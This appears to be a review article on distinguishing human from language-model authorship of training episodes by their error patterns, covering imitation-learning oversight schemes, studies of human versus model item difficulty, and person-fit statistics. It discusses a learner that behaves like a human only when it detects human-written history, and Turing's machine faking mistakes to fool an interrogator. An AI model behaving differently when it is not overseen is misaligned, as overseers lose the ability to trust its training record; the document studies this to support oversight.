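# Telling Human from Model Authorship by What Each Gets Right and Wrong, and Whether the Difference Can Be Hidden in Training Data

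## Why the author of a training episode might need to be hidden

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by giving it records of people, other machines, or both doing that task. People and language models (the systems behind chatbots) tend to succeed and fail on different questions, so a record can reveal its author even when its prose is too plain to do so. This is harmless for many uses, but the safety argument for some training schemes depends on the learner being unable to distinguish records produced by people from those produced by models.

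### Demonstrations and episodes

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes two ways a human expert can teach a machine. The expert can score what the machine does, and reinforcement learning then trains the machine to earn higher scores. Or the expert can do the task, and imitation learning trains the machine to behave more like the expert. A record of the expert doing the task, when used for imitation learning, is called a demonstration. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a demonstration as a list of pairs (s, a), where s is the state the expert faced and a is the action the expert took there, and notes that the expert need not be human. The learner is meant to acquire a policy from these pairs, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each state.

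The simplest method is behavioural cloning. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses the example of a driver. A recorder logs the driver's situation and each wheel movement and gear change, and a model learns to predict the action from the situation. Once the predictions are good enough, the model can drive by doing whatever it predicts. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

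An episode is one complete attempt at a task by a human or a model, such as driving across town, taking an exam, or finding and fixing a bug. Most episodes contain many actions, and the case for hiding the author depends on the learner having the earlier actions as input when it predicts the next one.

Imitation is a common way to train AI systems. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. Imitation also has an appeal for safety, because a system that predicts what its user would do, and does that, "never does anything you wouldn't do", as Christiano puts it in *Against mimicry*. He then argues that this guarantee fails when human and machine have different abilities. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially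 Safe*, are more confident that imitation is safe. They examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and reject all six. Cohen and Hutter write that this kind of training aims at "indistinguishability from humans", and no human has ever gained total control over humanity.

### How human and model episodes come to be mixed

Some mixing of human and model episodes is a by-product of ordinary practice. *Aviary* (2024), a paper on training language models to carry out scientific tasks, describes cloning from human episodes or from those of a stronger model. It also describes expert iteration, in which developers start with a store of demonstrations, perhaps written by a human expert. They let the current model attempt the tasks, add the attempts that pass a filter to the store, and retrain the model on it. As they repeat this process, a store that began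 as human work soon includes the model's work too.

Christiano's arrangement mixes them on purpose. *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that makes far more decisions than people could review. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin and consults a person only if the coin comes up heads, which has a probability of, say, 0.001%. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads and uses that prediction to decide what to do. Ten million decisions would need about a hundred consultations, and the person could spend hours on a choice the machine made in seconds.

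In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human produces the action itself. The system outputs an action x, which usually goes ahead. Occasionally, at random or because another program suspects an error, the process pauses before x takes effect. A human overseer then studies the situation without seeing x and produces an alternative, x′. A second AI system, the evaluator, receives both actions and guesses which one came from the human. If it guesses correctly, it gains 1 point and the first system loses 1 point; if it guesses wrong, the reverse happens. The first system therefore does best by producing an action the evaluator cannot distinguish from the human's.

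The human should choose an action x′ that they want done and that also looks as if the machine had produced it. Christiano expects practical systems to be very powerful in some respects and "subhuman in others", and if an overseer relies on skills the machine lacks, the machine has nothing it can copy.

The learner gets feedback only in the rare rounds in which a human takes part, so its good behaviour in the other rounds has to be inferred. Christiano makes this inference in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. People label a random subset of cases, which they choose after the learner has acted. If the learner cannot predict the choice, there can be no noticeable difference between the labelled cases and the rest, so a learner that behaves well on the labelled cases must also behave well on the others.

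### The reason for concealment

A secret coin flip is enough for a single decision, because the system commits to its choice before anyone knows how the coin landed. Longer episodes are harder. If a human takes over for a whole episode and the learner then trains on the record, it predicts the human's tenth action partly from the first nine, even though nobody could have predicted the coin. The argument for hiding the author starts from this problem.

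1. Training compares the learner's predictions with what the human did, in the episodes that the human produced.
2. In those episodes the earlier steps are human work. When the system runs alone, the earlier steps are its own.
3. If the two sorts of earlier steps look different, the learner can acquire two behaviours: continue as the human would after human-looking steps, and do something else after steps that look like its own.
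4. This pair of behaviours scores exactly as well in training as the single rule "always do what the human would do", because the training episodes never call on the second behaviour.
5. A perfect training record is therefore compatible with both, and "it does what the human would do" no longer follows for the episodes in which the system acts alone.

The "something else" in step 3 need not be sinister. It could be a habit left over from earlier training, or plain carelessness.

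The same point has a short mathematical form. Write d(h) for the probability that the learner departs from human behaviour after a history h, meaning everything in the episode so far. Training pushes down the average of d over histories that humans produced. Users care about its average over histories that the system produced. The gap between these averages can be no larger than the total variation distance between the two distributions of histories, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap):

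$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}[d] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[d] + \mathrm{TV}$$

If the learner departs from human behaviour 1% of the time in human episodes and the distance is 0.02, it departs at most 3% of the time in its own episodes. If the distance is close to 1, the inequality puts no useful limit on that rate. Longer episodes increase the distance because weak clues accumulate. A feature twice as common in human episodes as in model episodes is weak evidence of human authorship, but ten such independent features together multiply the odds by 1,024.

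This argument concerns what training permits. It does not establish that any model has learned two behaviours in this way, or even that models detect who wrote an episode, which experiments would have to test. One reason to doubt that the split would occur is that one rule is simpler than two, and learning algorithms tend to favour the simpler account. Cohen and Hutter address a related worry, that an imitator might plan optimally in some contexts and act like a human in the rest, and reply that such a model of the data would be "curiously cumbersome".

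That reply is somewhat convincing when human episodes are the only training targets. It is much less so when the store mixes human and model episodes, as in expert iteration, because the learner then has to predict the actions of both authors. A learner that identifies the author early will predict the rest of the episode better, so training favours learning a separate behaviour for each author over learning a single one.

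A training method can also openly record who chose each action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does this with a bit attached to each action, and its imitator learns only from the human's actions. The imitator keeps a weighted list of candidate models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate assigns to it. When the candidates disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator lets the human choose with the leftover probability. If a candidate that predicts different human behavior after machine-made steps still carried enough weight, it would therefore prompt the imitator to ask the human at the point where the difference mattered.

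In their toy example, an imitator with about half a million candidate models of the human picks restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it needed about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. However, the proofs assume that one of the candidates is correct, and ordinary training of a large neural network keeps no such list of candidates. Hiding who wrote an episode is an option for networks trained this way.

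### Style tells and content tells

A tell is any feature of an episode that helps to identify its author. Style tells are features of the wording, such as favourite phrases, sentence length and punctuation. A single editor could make most of them uniform by rewriting every episode, but this would not remove content tells, which are features of what the author says or does.

In an invented example, someone asks how many years separate the Treaty of Tordesillas from the Treaty of Zaragoza, and which book compares them. One answer reads: "The treaties date from 1494 and 1529, so 45 years separate them. A book compares them, but I cannot recall its title." The other reads: "The treaties date from 1494 and 1529, so 35 years separate them. The book that compares them is *The Two Meridians* by H. Almeida." The tone and vocabulary are the same, but the first author got an easy subtraction wrong and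 forgot a title, while the second subtracted correctly and made up a book. Most readers would guess that a person wrote the first answer and a model wrote the second, but they could be wrong, since people also invent references and models also make arithmetic mistakes.

Five kinds of content tell matter for the problem of concealment:

- A slip is an error on something the author knows how to do, like the 45 above.
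- A recall gap is a failure to produce something the author has met before, like the forgotten title. Its absence can be a tell too, when nobody with an ordinary memory could have retained so much.
- A blind spot is a kind of item within a domain on which an author fails again and again, while managing other items that seem just as hard.
- A confident fabrication is a specific false statement given as fact, with no sign of doubt.
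- Uneven expertise is the way an author's skill varies from one subject to another. A cardiologist may be superb on heart valves and lost in contract law, where a model might be passable in both.

An editor could find a slip, a recall gap or a fabrication in a single answer. Blind spots and uneven expertise become visible only over many items, so an editor who checks one answer at a time can miss them completely.

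### Turing's arithmetic

The idea of masking a content tell dates back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). In the imitation game Turing proposed there, an interrogator puts typed questions to a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Typing hides the players' voices, so the interrogator has to judge by what they say. Turing considered the objection that a few arithmetic problems would settle the matter, because the machine's "deadly accuracy" would unmask it. He answered that a machine built for the game would deliberately introduce mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He thought a man pretending to be a machine would fail, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once.

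In Turing's paper, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Turing is unlikely to have left the error there by accident. It is also a very human error, since forgetting to carry the 1 into the hundreds column gives exactly this result. Turing remarked that a mechanical fault would probably show itself in an unsuitable decision about what sort of mistake to make. A machine that got one sum in ten wrong by a random amount would not look human, even though it would have a human error rate.

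Language models now do well at the conversational Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators talk with a person and a machine at once for five minutes. The interrogators took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73% of the time. A test that targets a specific human limit is harder for language models to pass. In *Are they human?*, Schug and Lake (2026) used a serial recall task, in which people repeat a list in order and are limited by their working memory. By fitting cognitive models to the answers, they could tell online participants from language models, even when they had told the language models to imitate those limits.

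Turing's machine only had to win a game, so its wrong sums did no harm afterwards, but a model learns from the errors in its training data. Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives an example in which the human does the hiding. A person and a learning system play a video game, and the person sometimes collects a star, which the system cannot learn to do. A distinguisher, the program trying to identify the player, may then adopt the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". Christiano's remedy is for the human to stop collecting stars and get the best score possible without them. This removes the tell, but also any sign in the demonstration that stars are worth collecting. The treaty answers raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Correcting the 45 improves the lesson, but supplying the forgotten title replaces an honest admission of ignorance with knowledge the author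 did not have. Can content tells be masked without changing what the demonstration teaches?

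## Item-by-item comparisons of human and model errors

Researchers measure content tells by giving people and models the same items. They can then compare which items each group gets wrong and which wrong answers each group gives. People and models often fail on different items, but their wrong answers are more similar than this difference would suggest.

### Which items are hard for whom

Most of these studies use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Rank n items from easiest to hardest for people, rank them again for models, and let d be the difference between an item's two ranks. If there are no ties,

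$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's ρ is 1 when the two orders match, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five items run A, B, C, D, E from easiest to hardest for people, and B, D, A, E, C for models. The squared differences in rank add up to 14, so ρ is 0.3.

Real comparisons often come out near this value. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They took human answers from a dataset of over 1,700 people and ran two models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, on the same 400 puzzles. Success rates per puzzle correlated at 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model setting, and at 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. The correlations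 between model settings must be higher partly because three of the four settings are the same model.

Results on exams are similar. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (December 2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested 21 models on questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and both halves of the SAT, the American college admission test. Students had already answered every question, so the researchers knew how difficult each one was for people. They first showed each model a question with its correct answer and asked how hard students would find it. Averaged over the four exams, the correlation between the model's ratings and the difficulty for students was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

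A rating is only an opinion about someone else's trouble, so Li and colleagues also had the models answer the questions. They estimated each question's difficulty for models with the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the item's difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Under this formula, items have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker, and person-fit statistics measure how far one set of answers departs from that order. The correlation between item difficulty for models and for students was only 0.13 on the medical exam, and the highest correlation was 0.39, on SAT mathematics.

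The medical figure is low partly because models made few mistakes. For three quarters of the medical questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, which leaves little to rank. The same was true of 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. Questions from the students' easiest third that most models failed made up at most 1.3% on any of the four exams. The main sign of model authorship on such exams is therefore a correct answer to a question that a person would probably have got wrong.

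Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied the same Rasch model to far more models, between 4,354 and 5,870 for each of six sets of questions. They compared the resulting difficulties with signs people use to judge how hard a question is, such as school grade, experts' ratings, number of reasoning steps and answer length. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for models in a set of school word problems (0.49) but not in a set of competition mathematics problems (−0.08). These signs don't measure how often people answer incorrectly, so the study is stronger evidence about models than about people.

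Humans and models make different errors partly because they have read different things. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, collected 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app. Players got 41.9% right when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 40.5% when it had no Wikipedia entry. GPT-4o fell from 96.6% to 87.3%, and Swallow 70B, a model with extra training in Japanese, fell from 91.7% to 70.7%. Players could answer before the question ended, which probably lowered their scores, but this would not explain why only the models did much worse without a Wikipedia entry. One question asked for a portable light whose name comes from the Greek word for "torch". Two thirds of players correctly answered "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

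The result also depends on whether whole tasks or single items are compared. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, six tasks that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had done in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Children and models broadly agreed about which tasks were hard, and the better models agreed more with the children. Within a task, item-level correlations between children and models were mostly positive but modest. Compared with the models, children were better at addition and worse at fractions. A model could therefore score like a human on every task and still get different items wrong.

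Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that the order of difficulty for models was the reverse of that for people. They wrote questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate questions with pen and paper but no calculator or web search. They got 76% right in mathematics and symbol manipulation and 84% in vision. Eighteen models scored 98% in mathematics and symbol manipulation and 83% in vision, though they took only the questions that survived later checks. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction questions, which models almost always solved.

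The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions may have produced part of this reversal. They kept a candidate question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. In a category where models rarely fail, a question has to be trickier to meet that condition, and more people get trickier questions wrong too. The −0.64 is good evidence that such questions exist, but a poor estimate of the result for randomly chosen questions.

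### Wrong answers in common

Some of the evidence that models err like people comes from multiple-choice tests. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, took 3,202 four-option questions, each with answers from at least 50 students, and looked only at the questions a model got wrong. The smallest Qwen model tested, Qwen-0.5B, chose the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time, and the largest, Qwen-72B, did so 59.3% of the time. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33%.

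That agreement depends on the format. In these runs the model saw all four options and picked a letter. Liu and colleagues also scored each option by the probability the model gave its text after seeing only the question, which is closer to writing an answer unprompted. With this scoring, the models chose the students' most common wrong answer only 39% to 44% of the time.

It is also unclear whether 59.3% is a human-like rate. In an example Liu and colleagues use to explain their scoring, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so the most popular wrong option accounts for 46% of the students' errors. If real questions were like that, a model that chose this option in 59% of its errors would favour it more than students do, and a distinguisher with enough of the model's errors could detect the difference.

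Everyday reasoning gives stronger evidence of likeness. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes to complete. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove, but both people and models often missed it. Accuracy across the categories of scene correlated at 0.89 between people and the model that matched them best, Gemma-4-12b. (This is a Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their ranks.)

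Gemma-4-12b was right 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 reached 90% and 87%, but their answers matched people's less closely. The model that resembled people most was therefore one that few developers would choose for difficult work, and the resemblance decreased as accuracy rose.

For each wrong grid from a person or model, LeGris and colleagues had a language model make small edits to a program that solves the puzzle, and they kept any edited program that produced exactly the same wrong grid. They found such programs for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the errors from each model setting. The programs showed that people and models went wrong in similar ways. Both tended to use rules simpler than the true one, and both often applied the right operation with the wrong detail, such as always colouring the rightmost object when the rule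 was to colour the odd one out.

They then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the operations in these programs. A classifier's AUC is the probability that it rates a random model error as more model-like than a random human error, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69. They scored 0.68 to 0.77 against model settings less accurate than people, but only 0.57 to 0.63 against settings more accurate than people, which was not reliably above chance.

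An AUC of 0.67 for a single error is weak, but an episode can contain several errors. If the classifier's scores for humans and models follow normal curves of equal width, ten independent errors by one author would raise the AUC to about 0.92. But a capable model may not make ten errors. These studies suggest that, at least for strong models, which items an author fails is a better clue to authorship than how the author fails them.

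### Which people, and how much ability the errors reveal

Each of these studies compares models with a different group of people. Sugiura and colleagues did not know how skilled their quiz players were, while Li and colleagues' medical questions came with results from medical students. Tan and colleagues found that the smallest models matched the errors of less able children in mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, while larger models matched the errors of more able children. How human a model looks can therefore depend on the comparison group. Developers who buy demonstrations from specialists would need a comparison with specialists, but none of the studies so far tested experienced professionals at their own work.

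Working conditions also affect which errors people make. The people who took Humanity's First Exam had no calculator, but someone recording a demonstration normally would, and using it would prevent many arithmetic slips before any masking began.

Models also differ from one company to another. On questions that models had failed, Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A distinguisher trained on one company's models might therefore do badly on another's.

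An error does not prove inability either. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares chatbots with 267 first-year physics students. GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of its attempts at a question that 87% of the students got right. A translation quirk in the question's wording caused the failure, which is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability in physics. People's errors are not all due to carelessness. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 70 people a second try at scenes they had got wrong, and the participants tended to repeat their mistakes and would even defend them.

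The distinction between a slip and a real misunderstanding matters when masking an episode, because correcting a misunderstanding adds a skill that the author did not have, while correcting a slip does not. A distinguisher can ignore the distinction because it uses only the author's performance.

### Misprints and invented references

Newspaper corrections come closer to showing the errors professionals make at work. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted the errors in 234 correction notices that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023, all of which had got past the newspaper's own checks. The largest group was wrong names, such as Washington State for Oregon, with 57 cases. Errors in numbers, dates and units together made up another 79.

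Iwamoto and colleagues then sorted 620 false answers by language models in the same way. Models also swapped one name for another of the same kind, and they gave wrong numbers with the right number of digits. Three kinds of human error were almost missing:

- a written character that sounds the same as the right one (23 of the 234 corrections)
- a number of the wrong size, such as 2 tons for 20,000 tons (15)
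- a wrong unit or period, such as barrels for gallons (11)

These kinds of error make up 21% of the newspaper's corrections, but only one of the 620 model errors belonged to any of them. The comparison is looser than the exam studies because the journalists were writing news while the models were answering questions, and because researchers had deliberately induced 375 of the model errors. The first kind of error comes from the software people use to type Japanese, which a model does not need. It is therefore a good sign that a person wrote the text, but an editor could remove it without changing what the demonstration teaches.

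People associate models with fabrication more than with any other error, and invented references are the kind of fabrication that has been counted best. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that does not exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Many papers published in 2023 were written before chatbots were widely used, so that year's rate shows roughly how often people invent references without them.

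CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. The automatic checker had a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven of its alarms was false. Topaz and colleagues list other possible causes, including deliberate fraud and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research). The rise is hard to explain without language models, but it does not show that a model wrote any particular reference.

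Other counts show an increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 such references in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. The totals depend heavily on the method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the biomedical audit with a study by Zhao and colleagues, which estimated about 147,000 invented references in 2025 alone across four collections of papers.

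Invented references are far more common in the output of unaided models than in published papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models in which between 14% and 95% of the references were faulty. It also describes an analysis of 100 hallucinated references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Two thirds were invented outright, and all 100 had several details wrong. A person copying a reference might get the year or a page number wrong, but a reference in which the authors, title and journal are all wrong is much better evidence that a model wrote it.

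The absence of invented references is weak evidence of human authorship, because a model with a search tool can check that a paper exists and an editor can delete any that don't. Replacing an invented reference with a real one would teach a model trained on the text to cite sources it may not know, while deleting it without a replacement would leave a claim unsupported.

### How the tells have moved

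Turing expected accurate arithmetic to give a machine away, but early language models were so bad at sums that a wrong answer could point to a machine. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, answered 23% of the SAT mathematics questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 92%. By late 2026, models no longer have this weakness. They score 98% on the mathematical part of Humanity's First Exam, while unaided people score 76% on the candidate questions for it, so a run of perfect sums is again a sign of a machine. Harder mathematics is an even clearer sign. Kelly and colleagues mention that AI has helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, and few human demonstrators could produce anything like it.

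Failures of common sense then became the better-known sign of model authorship. When someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, Gemini and DeepSeek models have recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 items of this kind, in which the numbers make the question look like a calculation but the plan cannot work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined the task in 54.8% of cases, and the worst did so in 8.8%. Wu and colleagues kept items that a strong model had failed, so models would fail ordinary questions far less often. The paper gives no human score for comparison.

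The models usually had the knowledge they needed. They could often explain the obstacle when Wu and colleagues asked about it without the misleading task. Some noticed the obstacle during the task and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, went ahead in 86% of the cases where it recognised the obstacle.

Tells like this can fade within months. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions between May and July 2026, and chose ones that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or another current model had answered incorrectly. The five best models they later tested got 96% to 98% right in a single attempt. The remaining errors are mostly visual, since about three quarters of the wrong answers across all 18 models came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting overlapping objects.

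Inconsistency is another remaining sign of model authorship. Each question in the exam has three close variants, making a family of four, and Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, would do so for 92.4% of families, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 63.0%. When one of the stronger models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one version and got the other three right every time. To use this, a distinguisher would need to see the same author answer several near-identical questions. People are also inconsistent, as Studdiford and Lupyan's soup question shows.

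## Identifying the author from a pattern of right and wrong answers

A distinguisher usually has one set of answers to a range of different questions, and can rarely ask the same author several near-identical ones. The total score may not help much, because many people and models get about the same number right, but authors with equal totals can still differ in which questions they get wrong. Educational testers developed statistics for such patterns long before chatbots existed, partly to find students who had guessed or copied.

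### The Rasch model and Guttman errors

In terms of odds, the Rasch model that Li and colleagues used makes success depend only on ability θ minus difficulty β:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta-\beta$$

A test-taker with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty −1, a 73% chance at difficulty 0 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3.

If two items differ in difficulty by 2, the odds that someone who got exactly one of them right solved the easier one are e², or about 7.4 to 1. Ability cancels out, so these odds are the same for weak and strong students. General level in the subject therefore cannot explain why someone keeps failing the easier item in such pairs and solving the harder one.

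A pair with the easier item wrong and the harder one right is a Guttman error. The count of these pairs, G, is the simplest person-fit statistic. With the items in order from easiest to hardest, and x equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$G = \sum_{i<j}(1-x_i)\,x_j$$

Here are four ways to get three items right out of five:

| Answers, easiest item first | Guttman errors | G |
|---|---|---|
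| 11100 | none | 0 |
| 11010 | item 3 with item 4 | 1 |
| 01110 | item 1 with items 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 00111 | items 1 and 2, each with items 3, 4 and 5 | 6 |

The maximum G is the number of right answers times the number of wrong ones, so it is 6 for three right answers out of five.

Three other statistics refine the count. G* divides G by its maximum, so it lies between 0 and 1. U3 also weights errors by how far apart the items are in difficulty, measured in log odds. Failing an item that 95% of people pass while solving one that 20% pass is one Guttman error, and so is failing a 60% item while solving a 55% one, but U3 gives the first about 21 times the weight of the second. ZU3 rescales U3 to account for the total score. According to *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items*, U3 detects subtler departures than the plain count but is less reliable on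 short tests.

A high value means only that a pattern is unusual. Survey researchers use Guttman errors to find people who answer carelessly (*A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*). *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* (Felt, Castaneda and colleagues, 2017) lists guessing, cheating and "taking a different approach" among the possible causes of an unusual pattern on a mathematics test. The last of these would apply to a language model and also to some people.

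### ChatGPT's chemistry papers

Sorenson and Hanson (2024), in *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*, tested this idea on 20 university exams. According to Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used*, they had students' answers from five semesters and gave ChatGPT the same questions, nearly 1,000 of them. Inside Higher Ed reports that the model was ChatGPT 3.5.

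Raw statistics were not enough to distinguish ChatGPT from the students. ChatGPT always got certain questions right and certain others wrong, but its total scores fell among the students' totals, so its estimated ability looked ordinary too. Sorenson and Hanson also tried outfit, a person-fit statistic that averages the squared surprise of each answer. A wrong answer to a question that the test-taker had a 95% chance of getting right counts as 19 in this average, while any answer at even odds counts as 1. Outfit did not clearly separate ChatGPT from the students either.

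Sorenson and Hanson succeeded with a second fit of the outcomes, after fixing the ability scale using only questions with a high success rate. ChatGPT then stood out in both outfit and ability displacement, which is the gap between the ability fixed this way and the ability implied by all the answers.

An invented exam with ten easy questions (difficulty −2) and ten hard ones (difficulty 1) suggests why this helps. A typical student with 12 right answers gets about nine easy questions and three hard ones, which gives an estimated ability of about 0.2 whether we use only the easy questions or all twenty. A chatbot that also gets 12 right, but with seven easy questions and five hard ones, has an estimated ability of 0.2 from all twenty questions and −1.2 from the easy ones. The displacement is 1.3 for the chatbot and close to zero for the student.

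The method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of students on most of the 20 exams when the threshold was low enough to catch every ChatGPT paper. The AUC was above 0.9 on nearly all of them. In the university's announcement, Hanson described the false positive rate as "almost zero", which is more optimistic than these results. If four students in a class of 200 had used ChatGPT, the method with a 10% false positive rate would flag all four along with about 20 honest students. The distinguisher's flags would be more reliable on mixed training data. If models had produced half the episodes, about 91% of the flags would be correct at the same rates.

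Inside Higher Ed also reports that ChatGPT got nearly every difficult question right and nearly every easy one wrong. The university's announcement says this happened "sometimes", which is easier to believe, because a chatbot that regularly showed this pattern would have had an enormous outfit value without any refitting. Hanson told Inside Higher Ed that the answers have to go through the program six times, and that this is probably not worth the effort for an individual teacher.

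### Three chatbots on two tests

Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used more chatbots and a second subject. Their tests were a 22-item chemistry diagnostic taken by 931 high-school students and a 20-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. They ran ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times on each test, starting a new session every time and asking only for the final answers. They then mixed each chatbot's 20 papers with 380 from students, so that 5% came from the chatbot, and calculated G, G*, U3 and ZU3 with software that Tendeiro, Meijer and Niessen describe in *PerFit*.

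The chatbots' papers had significantly higher values in all 24 comparisons (three chatbots, two tests and four statistics). But a significant difference between groups is not enough to identify the author of an individual paper. The published test statistics correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.94 or more in chemistry, but only about 0.79 to 0.89 on the entrance exam. At an AUC of 0.8, a randomly chosen student's paper looks more machine-like than a randomly chosen chatbot's paper one time in five. The significance tests also treat 20 runs of one chatbot as 20 separate test-takers, so the very small p-values make the evidence about chatbots in general look stronger than it is.

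The chatbots also differed from one another, so a threshold tuned to one model could fail to detect another. In chemistry, ChatGPT differed from Gemini and Claude on G and ZU3. On the entrance exam, Claude and Gemini differed on three of the four statistics, and ChatGPT fell between them.

Strugatski and Alexandron then removed students to raise the chatbots' share. At 10%, most of the differences remained, though ZU3 no longer distinguished Gemini from the students. At 25%, ZU3 showed no significant difference for any chatbot on either test. G was the most robust, still distinguishing ChatGPT and Claude from the students in chemistry, and ChatGPT on the entrance exam.

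Part of the loss comes from the smaller sample, since only 60 students remained at 25%. But a gap as wide as the one at 5% would still have been highly significant with 60 students. The main reason is probably that these statistics estimate each item's difficulty from everyone in the data, so when chatbots make up a quarter of the test-takers, their answers affect which items count as easy and therefore look less odd. This helps concealment only if the distinguisher has no other source of information. Anyone with a set of papers known to be human can rank the items from those alone, whatever the share of chatbots in the data.

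### Newer chatbots

The three chatbots in that study date from 2024. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, again with 20 runs each. They looked for unusual items instead of unusual test-takers. For each item, they used each test-taker's score on the rest of the test to measure ability, then checked whether being a chatbot still predicted success on the item among test-takers with the same score.

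The chatbots performed differently from students of equal ability on ten of the 22 chemistry items, better on four and worse on six. They also performed differently on ten of the 40 items that Zeinfeld and colleagues took from the entrance exam. As a check, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times. This produced no false alarms on the entrance exam and only a few unstable items in chemistry, one of which was among the ten chemistry items above.

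The six chatbots together averaged 76% on the chemistry test and the students 71%, but some items were far apart:

| Item | What it requires | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Interpreting a model of particles in solution | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | Realising what "measured under the same conditions" implies about gas volumes | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | Keeping track of a solution's concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
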